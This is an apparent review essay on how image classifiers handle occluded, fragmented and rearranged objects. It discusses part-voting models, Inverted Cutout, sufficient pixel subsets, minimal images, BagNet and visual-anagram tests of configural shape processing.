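*Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion* (2026) reports that occluders related to the context made recognition harder for people than neutral-coloured ones did, but seemed to make it easier for CNNs. Perhaps people find it harder to separate an object from an occluder that blends in, while CNNs do better when the image contains fewer foreign colours and edges. If so, amodal completion helps people only when they can tell which surface is in front.

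### Letting visible parts vote

One way to make a model more resilient is to design it to identify an object from a few visible parts. Zhu and colleagues designed a model with two stages of voting. The first stage finds recurring patterns of activity in a middle layer of VGG-16, which serve as subparts. Each detected subpart votes for parts that usually lie at a certain distance and direction from it. A half-hidden wheel can still collect enough votes if the visible bits of tyre and hub are in the right places.

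In the second stage, the model identifies the object from its parts. It divides the image into grids of 4 by 4, 2 by 2 and 1 by 1 cells. In each cell, it records the highest confidence for each of 113 kinds of part, which makes 21 × 113 = 2,373 numbers. A final layer learns a weight for each number. For example, a licence plate low in the image is strong evidence for "bus". During training, the model ignores a random selection of the numbers so that it can't depend on any one of them.

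The team trained the model on 4,049 unoccluded photographs of five kinds of vehicle. They tested it on 500 images in which two to four pasted objects hid part of the vehicle, usually 60% to 80% of it.

| Model | Without occlusion | With occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 94.7% | 62.6% |
| Two-stage voting | 92.9% | 67.0% |
| Voting, positions ignored in the second stage | 89.9% | 58.9% |
| Voting, standard part detector in the first stage | 91.2% | 47.5% |

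The third row is some of the best evidence so far that arrangement can matter. Knowing the parts' positions added 3 points on complete vehicles and 8 on occluded ones. Sitawarin and colleagues' part-based classifier gained almost nothing from positions, but they tested it on objects without missing parts. Positions may matter more when most of the parts are hidden. Without them, the voting model did worse than plain VGG-16, so learning from part labels was not enough to make it resilient.

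The second stage registers where each part lies in the image and doesn't compare the parts with each other. Those positions show how the parts are arranged only because the vehicles mostly fill the frame in similar ways.

People scored 93.3% on the occluded vehicles. They typed whatever name came to mind, without knowing the five categories, and the score leaves out 5,359 of the 25,000 answers, which the team couldn't assign to exactly one category. Counting those answers as errors would lower the score to about 73%, so the model trails people by 6 to 26 points.

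*Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kortylewski, He and colleagues, 2020) introduces CompositionalNet, a classifier that explicitly models occluders as well as objects. It replaces the last layer of a CNN with a model that learns, for each label and viewpoint, which features to expect at each position, such as a car's tyres near the bottom. It also learns what occluders and backgrounds tend to look like, regardless of position, from images without any of the objects. At each position, it uses the score for the object or an occluder, whichever fits better, and then adds up the scores across positions.

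In an invented example with four positions, the left half of a car is visible and a tree hides the right half. Higher numbers mean a better fit.

| Explanation | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 (tree) | Position 4 (tree) | Sum | Sum with occluder option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 5 | 4 | −6 | −6 | −3 | 9 |
| Bus | 3 | 3 | −1 | −1 | 4 | 6 |
| Occluder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | | |

Without the occluder option, the tree counts heavily against "car" and the model outputs "bus". With the option, the model replaces the four negative numbers with zeros and outputs "car". It also produces a map of where the occluder is, even though nobody labelled occluders in training.

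This model falls between the two hypotheses about how classifiers work. It adds up evidence position by position, but each feature counts only in its expected position, so shuffling the car's parts would lower the score. The model is also unlikely to distinguish hidden parts from absent ones. If someone edited an image to replace a car's wheel with road, the road would probably fit the occluder option well, and the model would treat the wheel as covered.

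CompositionalNet did far better than VGG-16 on photographs of vehicles with real occluders, as the next table shows. A later paper of the same name, *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), also reports gains with ResNet-50 and ResNeXt. It reports that models were most robust when they combined features that tolerate occlusion with the search for occluders.

Yet CompositionalNet came last in the tests by Kassaw and colleagues, even on unoccluded images. They suggest that this is because the classes and scenes in their tests were more varied. Vehicles are rigid and appear from a few typical viewpoints, so the position of a tyre is much easier to predict than that of a parrot's wing or a cat's paw.

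### Training on small visible pieces

A simpler approach leaves the network unchanged and alters the training images. Cutout erases a random square from each image. Körschens, Bodesheim and Denzler introduced Inverted Cutout in *Occlusion-Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks via Inverted Cutout*. This method keeps a random square at its original place and size and erases everything else. In images of 224 by 224 pixels, the square's sides range from 16 to 128 pixels, so less than a third of the picture remains.

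Körschens and colleagues also trained the same network with Cutout squares of the same sizes. The table shows accuracy on real photographs of partly hidden vehicles. The last three rows differ only in how the team altered the training images.

| Model | Nothing hidden | 20–40% hidden | 40–60% hidden | 60–80% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 99.1% | 88.7% | 78.8% | 63.0% |
| CompositionalNet | 99.4% | 95.3% | 90.9% | 86.3% |
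| Körschens network, no erasing | 99.3% | 86.4% | 78.3% | 69.5% |
| Körschens network, Cutout | 99.2% | 91.2% | 87.2% | 75.3% |
| Körschens network, Inverted Cutout | 99.4% | 94.6% | 91.6% | 92.8% |

The last column covers only 73 images, but the 17.5-point difference between Cutout and Inverted Cutout amounts to about 13 of them, and the accuracies are averages over four training runs. Inverted Cutout also did better on the larger set of artificially occluded vehicles, averaging 96.2% against 92.6% for Cutout and 84.3% for no erasing. Neither method noticeably reduced accuracy on unoccluded images.

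Körschens and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the network can learn to rely on combinations of parts. Cutout leaves most of the object visible, so the network can learn to rely on parts that occur together, such as a front wheel and a rear wheel, and this combination is useless when an occluder hides one of them. Inverted Cutout never shows distant parts together, so the network has to learn how each small region relates to the label.

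This is plausible, but the experiments don't test it directly. Cutout made the network more resilient than ordinary training did, so it can't be creating much new dependence on combinations. At most, it fails to remove some of the dependence that ordinary training produces. The two methods also differ in how much they hide, not only in what stays visible together. Cutout erases at most a third of the image and Inverted Cutout at least two thirds, which is much closer to the heaviest occlusion in the test. Inverted Cutout may have worked better simply because its training images were more like the heavily occluded test images.

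A fairer test would hold the visible area constant. One network could train with a single window and another with two smaller windows far apart, so that the second could learn combinations of distant parts. If Körschens and colleagues are right, the second network should lose more accuracy when an occluder hides one side of the object. Researchers could also check whether the effects of hiding distant parts are additive.

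When the windows were fixed at 16 pixels, about half a percent of the picture, accuracy on unoccluded vehicles fell to between 48.5% and 89.7%, depending on the set-up. Larger windows generally worked better, and a random mixture of sizes worked best. Körschens and colleagues warn that the method may not suit tiny objects, because the window would often miss them.

Inverted Cutout produced the most resilient network in the table, even though it shows the network whole objects only when they are small. A network can therefore become very good at recognising half-hidden vehicles by learning what separate pieces indicate. It may also use the positions of the pieces, which the windows preserve, but this training could not teach it how one end of a bus relates to the other.

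Kassaw and colleagues found that neither Mixup nor CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training image into another, made a consistent difference on their more varied images. This is a reason for caution about training methods in general, though they didn't test Inverted Cutout.

### Borrowing features from an image generator

Mallick, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *D-Feat Occlusions*, tried to give classifiers something like amodal completion. They reasoned that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, must represent what is likely to be in a missing region because it can fill one in. In one method, they blacked out about half of an object's labelled parts, had the generator fill them in using the object's name as a prompt, and added the results to the training images. In the other, they ran each image through the generator and combined the generator's internal features with the classifier's.

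Researchers tested ConvNeXt and Swin on ImageNet photographs with random black patches and on about 300 photographs of objects partly hidden behind real objects. For comparison, they trained both networks on images with the missing parts left black.

| Training | ConvNeXt, intact | ConvNeXt, 80% black | ConvNeXt, real | Swin, intact | Swin, 80% black | Swin, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added images or features | 87.7% | 57.3% | 82.0% | 88.7% | 71.9% | 77.0% |
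| Parts blacked out | 88.0% | 59.3% | 86.7% | 88.8% | 72.8% | 88.3% |
| CutMix | 88.1% | 67.4% | 85.4% | 88.8% | 77.2% | 87.0% |
| Parts repainted | 88.0% | 69.8% | 87.1% | 89.0% | 78.0% | 89.2% |
| Generator's features added | 89.0% | 70.2% | 90.1% | 89.1% | 78.1% | 88.1% |

Both methods helped, and neither reduced accuracy on intact photographs. But on real occluders, blacking out the parts gave more than half of ConvNeXt's best gain and nearly all of Swin's. With about 300 photographs, the difference between 88.3% and 89.2% is two or three images.

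It is also unclear whether the generator helps by completing the object. The repainted training images show whole objects, so they don't train the network to handle missing parts. They may help by adding variety. The generator's features come from a model trained on far more images than the classifier, and they slightly improved accuracy even when nothing was hidden. Adding features from an equally well-trained model that doesn't fill in images would show whether completion causes the improvement. The feature method also has the practical drawback that every new photograph must pass through the generator before the classifier can label it.

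## How small a fragment is enough for a label

In an occlusion test, the experimenter chooses how much of an object stays visible and measures how often the classifier still gives the same label. Other experiments search each image for the smallest fragment that still produces the label. If a network recognises objects as organised wholes, these fragments should show some recognisable structure.

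### Searching for a sufficient subset

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) looked for sufficient input subsets. Each is a minimal set of pixels that keeps the probability of the predicted label above a chosen threshold when every other pixel is set to the average colour of all the images.

The search starts from the whole image. It masks each remaining pixel on its own, finds the one whose removal lowers the probability least, and keeps that pixel masked. It repeats this until every pixel is masked. Then it restores the pixels in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the probability reaches the threshold.

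Suppose an image has four pixels, A, B, C and D, which add 4, 2, 0.5 and −1.5 to the gap between the predicted label and the only other label. With all four pixels, the gap is 5 and the probability is 0.993. The search first masks D, which raises the gap to 6.5, and then masks C, B and A. When it puts A back, the gap is 4 and the probability is 0.982. If the threshold is 0.95, A alone is a sufficient subset. B and C also support the label, but they aren't needed to reach the threshold.

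Because the search discards pixels like D early, a network can be more confident when given a few pixels than when given the whole image. Carter and colleagues found this in all three CNNs they trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs with ten labels. When they kept only the 5% of pixels that the search would discard last, the average probability of the predicted label rose by 0.012 to 0.035.

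On ImageNet, the original search would need about 4 billion runs of the network for each image, so the team used the gradient to estimate the effect of masking each pixel, and masked 100 pixels at a time. The resulting subsets are still sufficient but may be larger than necessary. Neither version tries every combination of pixels, so both may miss smaller subsets.

With a threshold of 0.99, the CIFAR-10 networks needed an average of 2.2% to 2.5% of the pixels, or 22 to 26 out of 1,024. On ImageNet, with a threshold of 0.9, the CNN Inception v3 needed 9.1%. The average for each label ranged from 1.1% for "bearskin" to 40.0% for "English foxhound". Three of the five labels that needed the most pixels are dog breeds, which have many close alternatives.

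Most of the subsets look like meaningless scattered dots. The subset for a pizza photograph lies mainly on the edge of the plate and the table, the one for a giant panda includes bamboo, and the one for a traffic light consists of sky. Across 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the selected pixels clustered near the borders, and Carter and colleagues conclude that the network relies heavily on backgrounds. But the search method may be partly responsible. On CIFAR-10, where the team could run both versions of the search, the gradient version also tended to select pixels near the edges, while the original version selected pixels in different locations.

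Four people tried to classify 100 CIFAR-10 images from the same kind of pixel subset. They were right 19.2% of the time with 5% of the pixels, 40.0% with 30% and 68.2% with 50%. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time, and people classify about 94% of the intact images correctly. The networks classified 92% to 95% of their own 5% subsets correctly, about the same as for whole images.

The comparison is unfair to people because the search chose the pixels to suit a particular network. When Carter and colleagues gave the pixels chosen for one ResNet18 to another that differed only in the random values it started training from, the second network's accuracy was 25.8%. A ResNet20 reached 29.2% and a VGG16 27.5%, so these networks did only slightly better than people.

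### Whether the networks overinterpret

Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a network finds strong evidence for a label in image regions that mean nothing to people. They argue that the patterns in these regions are real regularities in the benchmark, which networks can learn instead of more complex relationships between the pixels and the label.

An image with 95% of its pixels blank is unlike anything in the training data, so a network's confidence in it may be a poor guide to how the network handles ordinary photographs. Missingness bias makes this a serious objection. The networks' accuracy fell to about 10%, which is chance level, on images that kept a random 5% of their pixels. The search runs the network on about half a million masked versions of each CIFAR-10 image, so it may just find the rare ones that happen to keep the label. This would also explain why the pixel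 subsets it finds work so badly on other networks.

Carter and colleagues reply with a retraining experiment similar to ROAR, in which they trained new networks only on 5% subsets. These networks classified the subsets of the test images about as accurately as ordinary networks classify whole images. Networks retrained on random 5% subsets reached only 50% to 54% accuracy.

A retrained network can still use the shape of the mask. If the search tended to keep pixels near the top of the image for aeroplanes and near the bottom for ships, a new network could learn the labels from the positions of the remaining pixels alone. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that such a leak can greatly distort the results. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) adds that the leak prevents researchers from measuring how much information the masking removed.

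As a precaution, Carter and colleagues ran the search on the label that the original network predicted, not on the true label, so the subsets of misclassified images contain no hint of the right answer. However, the prediction was right for more than nine images in ten, so a hint about it is nearly as useful as a hint about the true label. Their results suggest that the new networks benefited from such hints. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy.

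| Network that chose the pixels | Accuracy of this type on whole images | ResNet20 trained on the subsets | ResNet18 trained on the subsets | VGG16 trained on the subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 92.1% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

Accuracy depended almost entirely on which network had chosen the pixels. Carter and colleagues take the similar numbers within each row as evidence that the patterns are valid for any network. But ResNet20 was 92.5% accurate after training on whole images and 94.9% accurate after training on the 5% of pixels that the better ResNet18 had chosen. Those pixels can't contain more evidence than the whole image, so the improvement presumably came from ResNet18's choice. Training a network on the masks alone, with every chosen pixel painted white, would show how well the label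 can be predicted from the pixels' positions.

Random pixels can't leak the label, so they give a better measure of how accurate a classifier can be with only a few pixels. Inception v3 was 77.2% accurate on whole ImageNet photographs. After retraining, it was 71.4% accurate with the chosen 10% of the pixels and 64.5% accurate with a random 10%. When the correct label only had to be among the five highest-scoring ones, it was slightly more accurate with the random pixels (85.4% against 83.7%). A random 10% is about 8,940 pixels, about as many as in a 95-by-95 picture, so these images may still show much of the object. The results therefore support the claim that the benchmark requires few pixels, but not that those pixels are meaningless.

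Networks are often overconfident, but this doesn't explain the small subsets that suggest overinterpretation. Rescaling ResNet20's probabilities to match how often it was right only increased its subsets from 2.4% to 2.9% of the image. The subsets were also smaller for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones. The networks were less confident about the misclassified images, which would normally make the subsets larger. This links smaller subsets to errors on whole images, but it doesn't show that they cause the errors.

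These networks can make a confident prediction from pixels that a person would not call an object. They may not rely on the same few pixels in an intact photograph, because an image can contain many sets of pixels that are each enough for the prediction, and a network may add up the evidence from all of them.

Carter and colleagues made the subsets larger in two ways. The first was ensembling, which averages the scores of several separately trained networks. An ensemble of five ResNet18s was 96.1% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.2% for a single one. The second was input dropout, which blanks out a random 20% of the pixels in both training and testing. It lowered ResNet18's accuracy to 94.2% but raised its accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images from 75.1% to 80.4%.

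The team regards larger subsets as a sign of less overinterpretation, because people classified images more accurately when they saw more pixels. But both methods, ensembling and input dropout, should enlarge the subsets even if the subsets only reflect oddities in how a network responds to blank images. A subset that depends on one network's oddities is unlikely to work on all five members of an ensemble, and input dropout makes blank pixels more familiar to the network. Asking people to classify the larger subsets would help show whether they are more meaningful.

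### Minimal images for people and networks

People are much better at recognising an intact piece of a photograph than scattered pixels. Ullman, Assif and colleagues looked for the smallest recognisable pieces by repeatedly cropping photographs or lowering their resolution and asking people to name the object (*Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, 2016). A piece is a minimal image if at least half of the people recognise it but fewer than half recognise any slightly smaller or coarser version. A minimal image can be as small as about 10 by 10 pixels, which is about twice as many pixels as in a 5% subset of a CIFAR-10 image.

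People's recognition drops sharply when a minimal image is reduced slightly. The recognition gap is the difference between the proportion of people who recognise the minimal image and the proportion who recognise the reduced version, so rates of 90% and 20% give a gap of 0.7. The average gap was 0.71 for people but only 0.14 for computer models on the same images. Ullman and colleagues concluded that people are sensitive to the precise configuration of features in a way that the models are not, and that human vision uses features and processes that the models lack.

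The choice of images weakens this evidence that people follow the configuration hypothesis and models do not. The researchers chose the images at the point where people begin to fail. A model could show a small gap because it already failed on the larger version or still succeeded on the smaller one.

Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019), in *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for the points where networks begin to fail. They ran VGG-16, Inception and a ResNet on every square crop of several sizes from 500 ImageNet photographs. They counted a crop as fragile if moving it by one pixel, or shortening its sides by two pixels, changed whether the correct label was among the network's five highest-scoring labels.

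All three networks had many fragile crops. Even when the crop's sides were 80% as long as the photograph's shorter side, almost one crop in 50 was fragile for the ResNet when shrunk. Smaller crops were fragile more often. A stricter definition, closer to the one used for people, requires every possible way of shrinking the crop by two pixels to change the result. About one in 250 crops met this definition when their sides were 20% as long as the photograph's.

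Making a crop smaller changed the label from wrong to right about as often as from right to wrong. If the lost pixels mattered because they contained evidence for the label, the change should usually have been from right to wrong. This suggests that most of these failures come from instability in the network's response rather than from the loss of essential evidence.

Sensitivity to an object's position doesn't fully explain the instability. Srivastava and colleagues tested this with pooling, which keeps only the strongest response to each feature within an area. They placed 12-pixel pictures on a black background and moved them by one pixel. This changed a small CIFAR-10 network's label 75% of the time with small pooling areas and 10% of the time when pooling covered the whole image. But about 65% of 12-pixel crops were still fragile with whole-image pooling. Moving a crop adds new pixels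 at one edge and cuts off others, and pooling can't compensate for these changes. More varied training images and methods that discourage overfitting also reduced the number of fragile crops but left many.

The team then showed people 40 of the ImageNet crops that networks had classified correctly, along with the slightly smaller versions that the networks had misclassified. The networks' average confidence differed by 56 percentage points between the two versions, while people's accuracy differed by an average of 14.5 points. The human figure may be too high, because a separate group of only 20 people judged each version. If the 14.5-point average ignores which version did better, groups this small would differ by about 10 points even on identical images.

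Networks' minimal images are also in different places from people's. In six photographs from the original human study, people had an average of 5.3 minimal images per photograph and networks had 13.4, and their locations overlapped by less than 6%. People's minimal images centred on meaningful parts, such as an eagle's head and wing, while the networks' contained mostly background.

Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, repeated the human procedure more closely with a network. They started from the whole photograph and at each step kept the smaller or coarser version with the highest probability for the correct label. They stopped when every further reduction lowered the probability below 0.5. On the photographs from the human study, the average recognition gap was 0.99. For a pair of glasses, for example,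 the probability fell from 0.9999 to 0.0002 in one step. The team calculated the gap from the best-recognized of the reduced versions, while Ullman and colleagues used the worst-recognized, so the network's gap would be at least as large by the original definition.

The numbers still measure different things. The gap of 0.71 is in the share of people who recognise an object, whereas the gap of 0.99 is in a single network's confidence. One person's answer can also switch from right to wrong in one step, but averaging over many people makes the change look more gradual. A closer comparison would measure the share of separately trained networks that recognise each crop.

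Even so, a sharp drop in recognition is weak evidence for the configuration hypothesis. Funke and colleagues found such a drop in BagNet-33, which uses patches of 33 by 33 pixels and can't use their arrangement. A model that adds up cues can therefore also suddenly stop recognizing an object when a crop removes a few important pixels.

### What BagNet shows about ImageNet

Brendel and Bethge built BagNet by replacing most of the 3 by 3 filters in a ResNet-50 with filters that cover a single position, so no unit can combine information across an area larger than one patch. The network computes 2,048 features for each patch and uses them to score it. Unlike a network given a sufficient subset, BagNet uses the whole photograph, but only as an unordered collection of patches.

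A classifier using patches of 17 by 17 pixels, each covering about 0.6% of the image, ranked the correct label among its top five for 80.5% of ImageNet images, matching AlexNet. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, each covering 2.2% of the image, the figure was 87.6%.

Counting the patches that look like part of an object, such as a flamingo, works almost as well for BagNet-33 as using each patch's exact score. When Brendel and Bethge replaced every patch score with 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 if it didn't, the model's accuracy fell by only 3 to 4 points with a suitable threshold.

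BagNet-33's mistakes are what one would expect from its method. It labelled a photograph of a cleaver "granny smith" because the edges of some green cucumber pieces looked like apples, and labelled a miniskirt "book jacket" because of prominent lettering. VGG-16 also got both photographs wrong.

BagNet does well on ImageNet without using any arrangement larger than a small patch, so high accuracy on the benchmark is not evidence that a network represents how an object's parts fit together. *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* reports a similar result on Sketchy, a dataset of images with little texture. Letting CNNs combine information over areas larger than 47 by 47 pixels improved their accuracy only a little. Within areas of that size, though, the networks could learn spatial relations between finer features.

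The evidence is mixed on whether ordinary networks work like BagNet. BagNet-33's scores correlated with VGG-16's at 0.88, but two accurate networks will agree on many images however they work. Brendel and Bethge also masked the 100 small squares that most affected BagNet's output, about 13% of the image, and tested other networks on the masked images. When they used BagNet-17 to choose the squares, ResNet-50's average probability for its leading label fell to 0.26. The best of four standard methods for finding important pixels lowered it only to 0.38, even though those methods had access to ResNet-50 itself. Both networks therefore rely on the same regions, but ResNet-50 could still combine them differently.

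Funke and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and BagNet-33 on a task that the two models solve differently, distinguishing closed outlines from open ones among distracting lines. ResNet-50 was 99.95% accurate and BagNet-33 nearly 90%, even though the task seems to require following the outline all the way round. The distracting lines in the training images were all fairly long, so a short line with a loose end meant that the outline was open, and BagNet could detect this within a single patch.

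Adding distracting lines with shorter segments made BagNet fail, but ResNet-50 still did well, so it can't have relied heavily on the cue BagNet used. ResNet-50's accuracy fell almost to chance when the lines changed in thickness or colour, so it hadn't learned what people mean by a closed outline either.

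## The same parts in a different arrangement

Rearranging an object's parts is a more direct test than removing them of whether a model recognises the object as a whole, because the evidence from each part is still there. The score should then fall only if the model relies on how the parts are arranged.

Cutting up a picture damages any cue that crosses a cut and creates false edges where the pieces meet, so the score may fall even for a model that only adds up cues and ignores their arrangement. A model that does represent the arrangement may still give the same label, because one piece is enough to identify the object. Researchers have handled these problems differently and have reached different conclusions about the same networks.

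### Elephant skin and Frankenstein animals

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues asked whether networks recognise objects by texture or by shape. They used style transfer to repaint pictures of one object with the surface patterns of another, producing, for example, a cat with elephant skin. People chose the shape about 95% of the time, while networks like ResNet-50 typically chose the texture in 70% to 80% of trials, according to a summary by Doshi, Fel and colleagues in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*.

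This result made "texture bias" a standard description of CNNs. It fits the success of BagNet, because fur is recognizable wherever it appears in the picture. But choosing the category that matches the shape doesn't show that a network uses how the parts are arranged. The outline of a single ear is also shape, and a network that only adds up separate cues could choose "cat" because of it.

Baker, Lu and colleagues tested local and global shape separately in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018). In one experiment, they scrambled the parts of silhouettes while preserving many of the local edges. People's accuracy fell to 28%, but the networks gave the same labels as before. Changing the local edges while preserving the overall shape had the opposite effect. The team concluded that the networks encode short stretches of contour and how neighbouring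 stretches relate, but not the overall shape they form.

In a simpler manipulation, Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, cut animal silhouettes in half horizontally, mirrored the bottom half and rejoined the halves. A bear's hind legs might be under its head. These "Frankensteins" confused people but not the CNNs. According to AZoLifeSciences' *DCNNs are insensitive to object configuration* (2022), making the networks' training and architecture more brain-like didn't help, and Elder speculated that networks would need to learn a broader range of tasks than naming categories.

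Silhouettes are useful because they remove texture, which forces people and networks to use contours, but they are also unusual images for a network trained on photographs. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* cites an earlier finding that CNNs classify silhouettes with only about 40% accuracy. Accuracy that low leaves little room for a further drop when half of the silhouette is mirrored. Doshi and colleagues add that the manipulation doesn't work on symmetrical shapes, which look the same after mirroring.

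### Two animals from sixteen squares

Doshi and colleagues made pairs of pictures from the same pieces, which avoided both silhouettes and damaged objects. Each picture is a 4-by-4 grid of squares. For example, the squares form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. Neither picture is a scrambled version of a normal one, so each has its own right answer.

The pairs came from an image generator, which starts with random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by a text description. At each step, the team computed the correction that would make the picture more like the first animal. They then rearranged the squares, computed the correction for the second animal, put that correction back in the original order and combined the two corrections. Gradually, the squares came to form the first animal in the original order and the second when rearranged. The descriptions asked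 for black paint on a grey background, so that texture and colour would not help identify either animal.

The set has 72 pairs from nine categories: bear, bunny, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf. The configural shape score is the share of pairs for which a model labels both pictures correctly:

configural shape score = pairs with both labels correct / all pairs

The score counts pairs rather than single pictures. Random guessing gets both pictures right in 1/9 × 1/9 of the pairs, or about 1.2%.

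| Invented model | Both right | One right | Neither right | Accuracy on single pictures | Configural shape score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure cue-adder | 0 | 10 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Weak use of arrangement | 3 | 6 | 1 | 60% | 30% |
| Strong use of arrangement | 7 | 2 | 1 | 80% | 70% |

The cue-adder finds the same cues in both pictures of a pair, so it gives both the same label, and one of the labels must be wrong. Its accuracy on single pictures can still reach 50%, far above the 11% expected from guessing. The first two models perform similarly on single pictures, but only the second ever labels both pictures in a pair correctly.

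Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained model checkpoints. The table shows some of the scores they report. "Supervised" means that a model learned from category labels.

| Model | Training | Pairs right, of 72 | Configural shape score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-17 | supervised | 1 | 1.4% |
| BagNet-9 | supervised | 2 | 2.8% |
| BagNet-33 | supervised | 4 | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | supervised | 12 | 16.7% |
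| ViT-B/16 | supervised | 17 | 23.6% |
| ViT-B/16, relative positions | supervised | 28 | 38.9% |
| ViT-B/16, rotary positions | supervised | 37 | 51.4% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | images without labels | 44 | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | images with captions | 56 | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | images with captions | 56 | 77.8% |

SigLIP2, a newer version of SigLIP, is also among the best. The paper shows its score and the human score only on a graph, and describes the top models as approaching human level. In the human test, people saw each picture for 750 milliseconds, followed by half a second of noise, and then chose one of nine animal icons. The paper calls the test small-scale and its result an approximate baseline, so it doesn't establish whether the best models match people.

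With 72 pairs, the margin of error on DINOv2's 61.1% is about 11 points. ResNet-50 and the standard ViT differ by only five pairs, but both trail the top models by far too much to be chance. The team later made 1,440 pairs and tested all 86 models again. The old and new scores correlated at 0.99.

These results are the clearest evidence so far that some image models use the arrangement of parts. They also show that ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to which models do. The supervised ViT-B/16 labels 76.4% of ImageNet photographs correctly and SigLIP ViT-B/16 75.0%, yet SigLIP gets more than three times as many pairs right. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because SigLIP matched the pictures directly to descriptions of the categories, while the supervised model's answers came from its ImageNet labels. But EVA-CLIP, which also answered through ImageNet labels, did just as well as SigLIP.

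### Patterns at the seams

Rearranging the squares also changes what lies along their borders. The two halves of an eye, for example, may meet at a border in the wolf but not in the elephant. A model could identify each animal from such local patterns. Doshi and colleagues call this border hacking and used BagNet to test for it.

BagNet-33's patches are large enough to span a seam between pieces, but the network can't relate distant parts of the picture to each other. It labels 61.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly but got only four pairs right, so patterns up to 33 pixels wide are not enough for this task. One passage in the paper mentions rotating the pieces as well as moving them. Rotation would change the local patterns, but evidently not in a way that helps BagNet-33.

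The control doesn't rule out a model that relies on regions larger than BagNet's patches but smaller than the whole object. The squares are 64 pixels wide, so a model that used 100-pixel patches could often detect an ear next to an eye without registering where the legs are. A high configural shape score therefore shows that a model uses arrangement over distances larger than BagNet's patches, but not that the arrangement of the entire animal matters.

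The pictures' unusual style, black paint on grey, probably isn't why the low-scoring models fail. Doshi and colleagues found that even these models can label single pictures from the set correctly.

### Following the interactions between patches

In a vision transformer, patches can affect each other only through attention, so an experimenter can block some of these connections and measure the effect. Doshi and colleagues did this in DINOv2-B/14, which divides an image into a 16 by 16 grid of patches. In one attention layer at a time, they let each patch exchange information either only with patches at most one or two steps away or only with patches further away than that. The extra token that gathers the result kept all its connections.

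Allowing only the short connections greatly reduced the configural shape score, most of all in the middle layers, while allowing only the long ones barely changed it. The supervised ViT-B/16 depended less on long connections. The team concludes that the early layers process patches locally, the middle layers reinterpret each patch based on distant ones, and the late layers collect the result.

However, the first condition blocks about 95% of the connections and the second only about 5%. This is because only 13 of the 256 patches, including the patch itself, are within two horizontal or vertical steps of a given patch. Some of the damage may come from losing so many connections, whatever their length, so blocking the same number of randomly chosen connections would be a better comparison. The results for the supervised ViT partly address this problem, because the same blocking disturbed that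 model less, although its score was already low and had less room to fall.

A second analysis also covers CNNs. Each layer of a network represents an image as a list of numbers, and cosine similarity measures how closely two lists agree in direction. The team compared three kinds of image pairs, with 60 of each: the same pieces forming different animals, different pieces forming different animals, and different pieces forming the same animal.

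In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, pictures made from the same pieces were the most similar. Just past the middle of the network, pictures of the same animal started becoming more alike, and by the last layers, sharing pieces no longer affected how similar two pictures were. In ResNet-50, sharing pieces mattered more than showing the same animal, even in the last layers.

Across all the models, the configural shape score correlated with the influence of the animal on the last layer (0.80) and with the influence of the pieces (−0.70). For a classifier, the score and these influences partly measure the same thing, since a network that labels both pictures correctly has to represent them differently. The correlations were even stronger for DINOv2 models (0.94 and −0.86), which learned without category labels.

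*When Models See Wholes* (2026), a conference presentation by the same team, returns to the mechanism. It reports that models with high configural shape scores preserve the spatial layout of the patches into deeper layers, while the content of each patch comes to reflect its surroundings. Removing the influence of the surroundings in the middle layers made the score fall sharply.

### Training or position codes

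Doshi and colleagues attribute high scores mainly to the training objective. DINOv2 trains one network on small crops of an image to match the output of a second network that receives larger crops, so the first has to infer the whole from a fragment. Training on captions may have a similar effect, since a crop of a photograph has to match a caption for the entire scene. The team contrasts these methods with MAE, which trains a model to reconstruct missing patches pixel by pixel. They think this isn't enough on its own to produce high scores, perhaps because a model can often reconstruct a patch from its immediate neighbours.

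This agrees with Elder's guess that naming categories is too narrow a task. Trivedy, Almalki and Latecki (2025), in *Learning Object Focused Attention*, changed the objective differently, penalising a transformer during training when an object's patches attend to anything outside that object. They report that, in patch-shuffling tests, the resulting model captures overall shape better than ordinary ViTs.

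But the rotary-position result in the table doesn't fit well with an explanation based mainly on training objectives. A standard ViT's position embeddings encode each patch's absolute location. Relative and rotary encodings instead make the match between two patches depend on the offset between them, such as "three to the left and one up". The supervised ViT with rotary positions also learned from category labels, yet it got 37 pairs right, more than twice as many as the standard version and only seven fewer than DINOv2-B/14. How a model encodes position may therefore matter about as much as its training objective. Doshi and colleagues don't say whether the two versions were otherwise trained the same way, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

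The amount of training data is another possible cause, because the top models trained on far more images than ImageNet contains. Some CNNs among the 86 models also trained on very large collections, but the best scores all belong to transformers trained on captions or without labels. A proper test would involve training one architecture on the same images with different objectives, and separately with different position codes.

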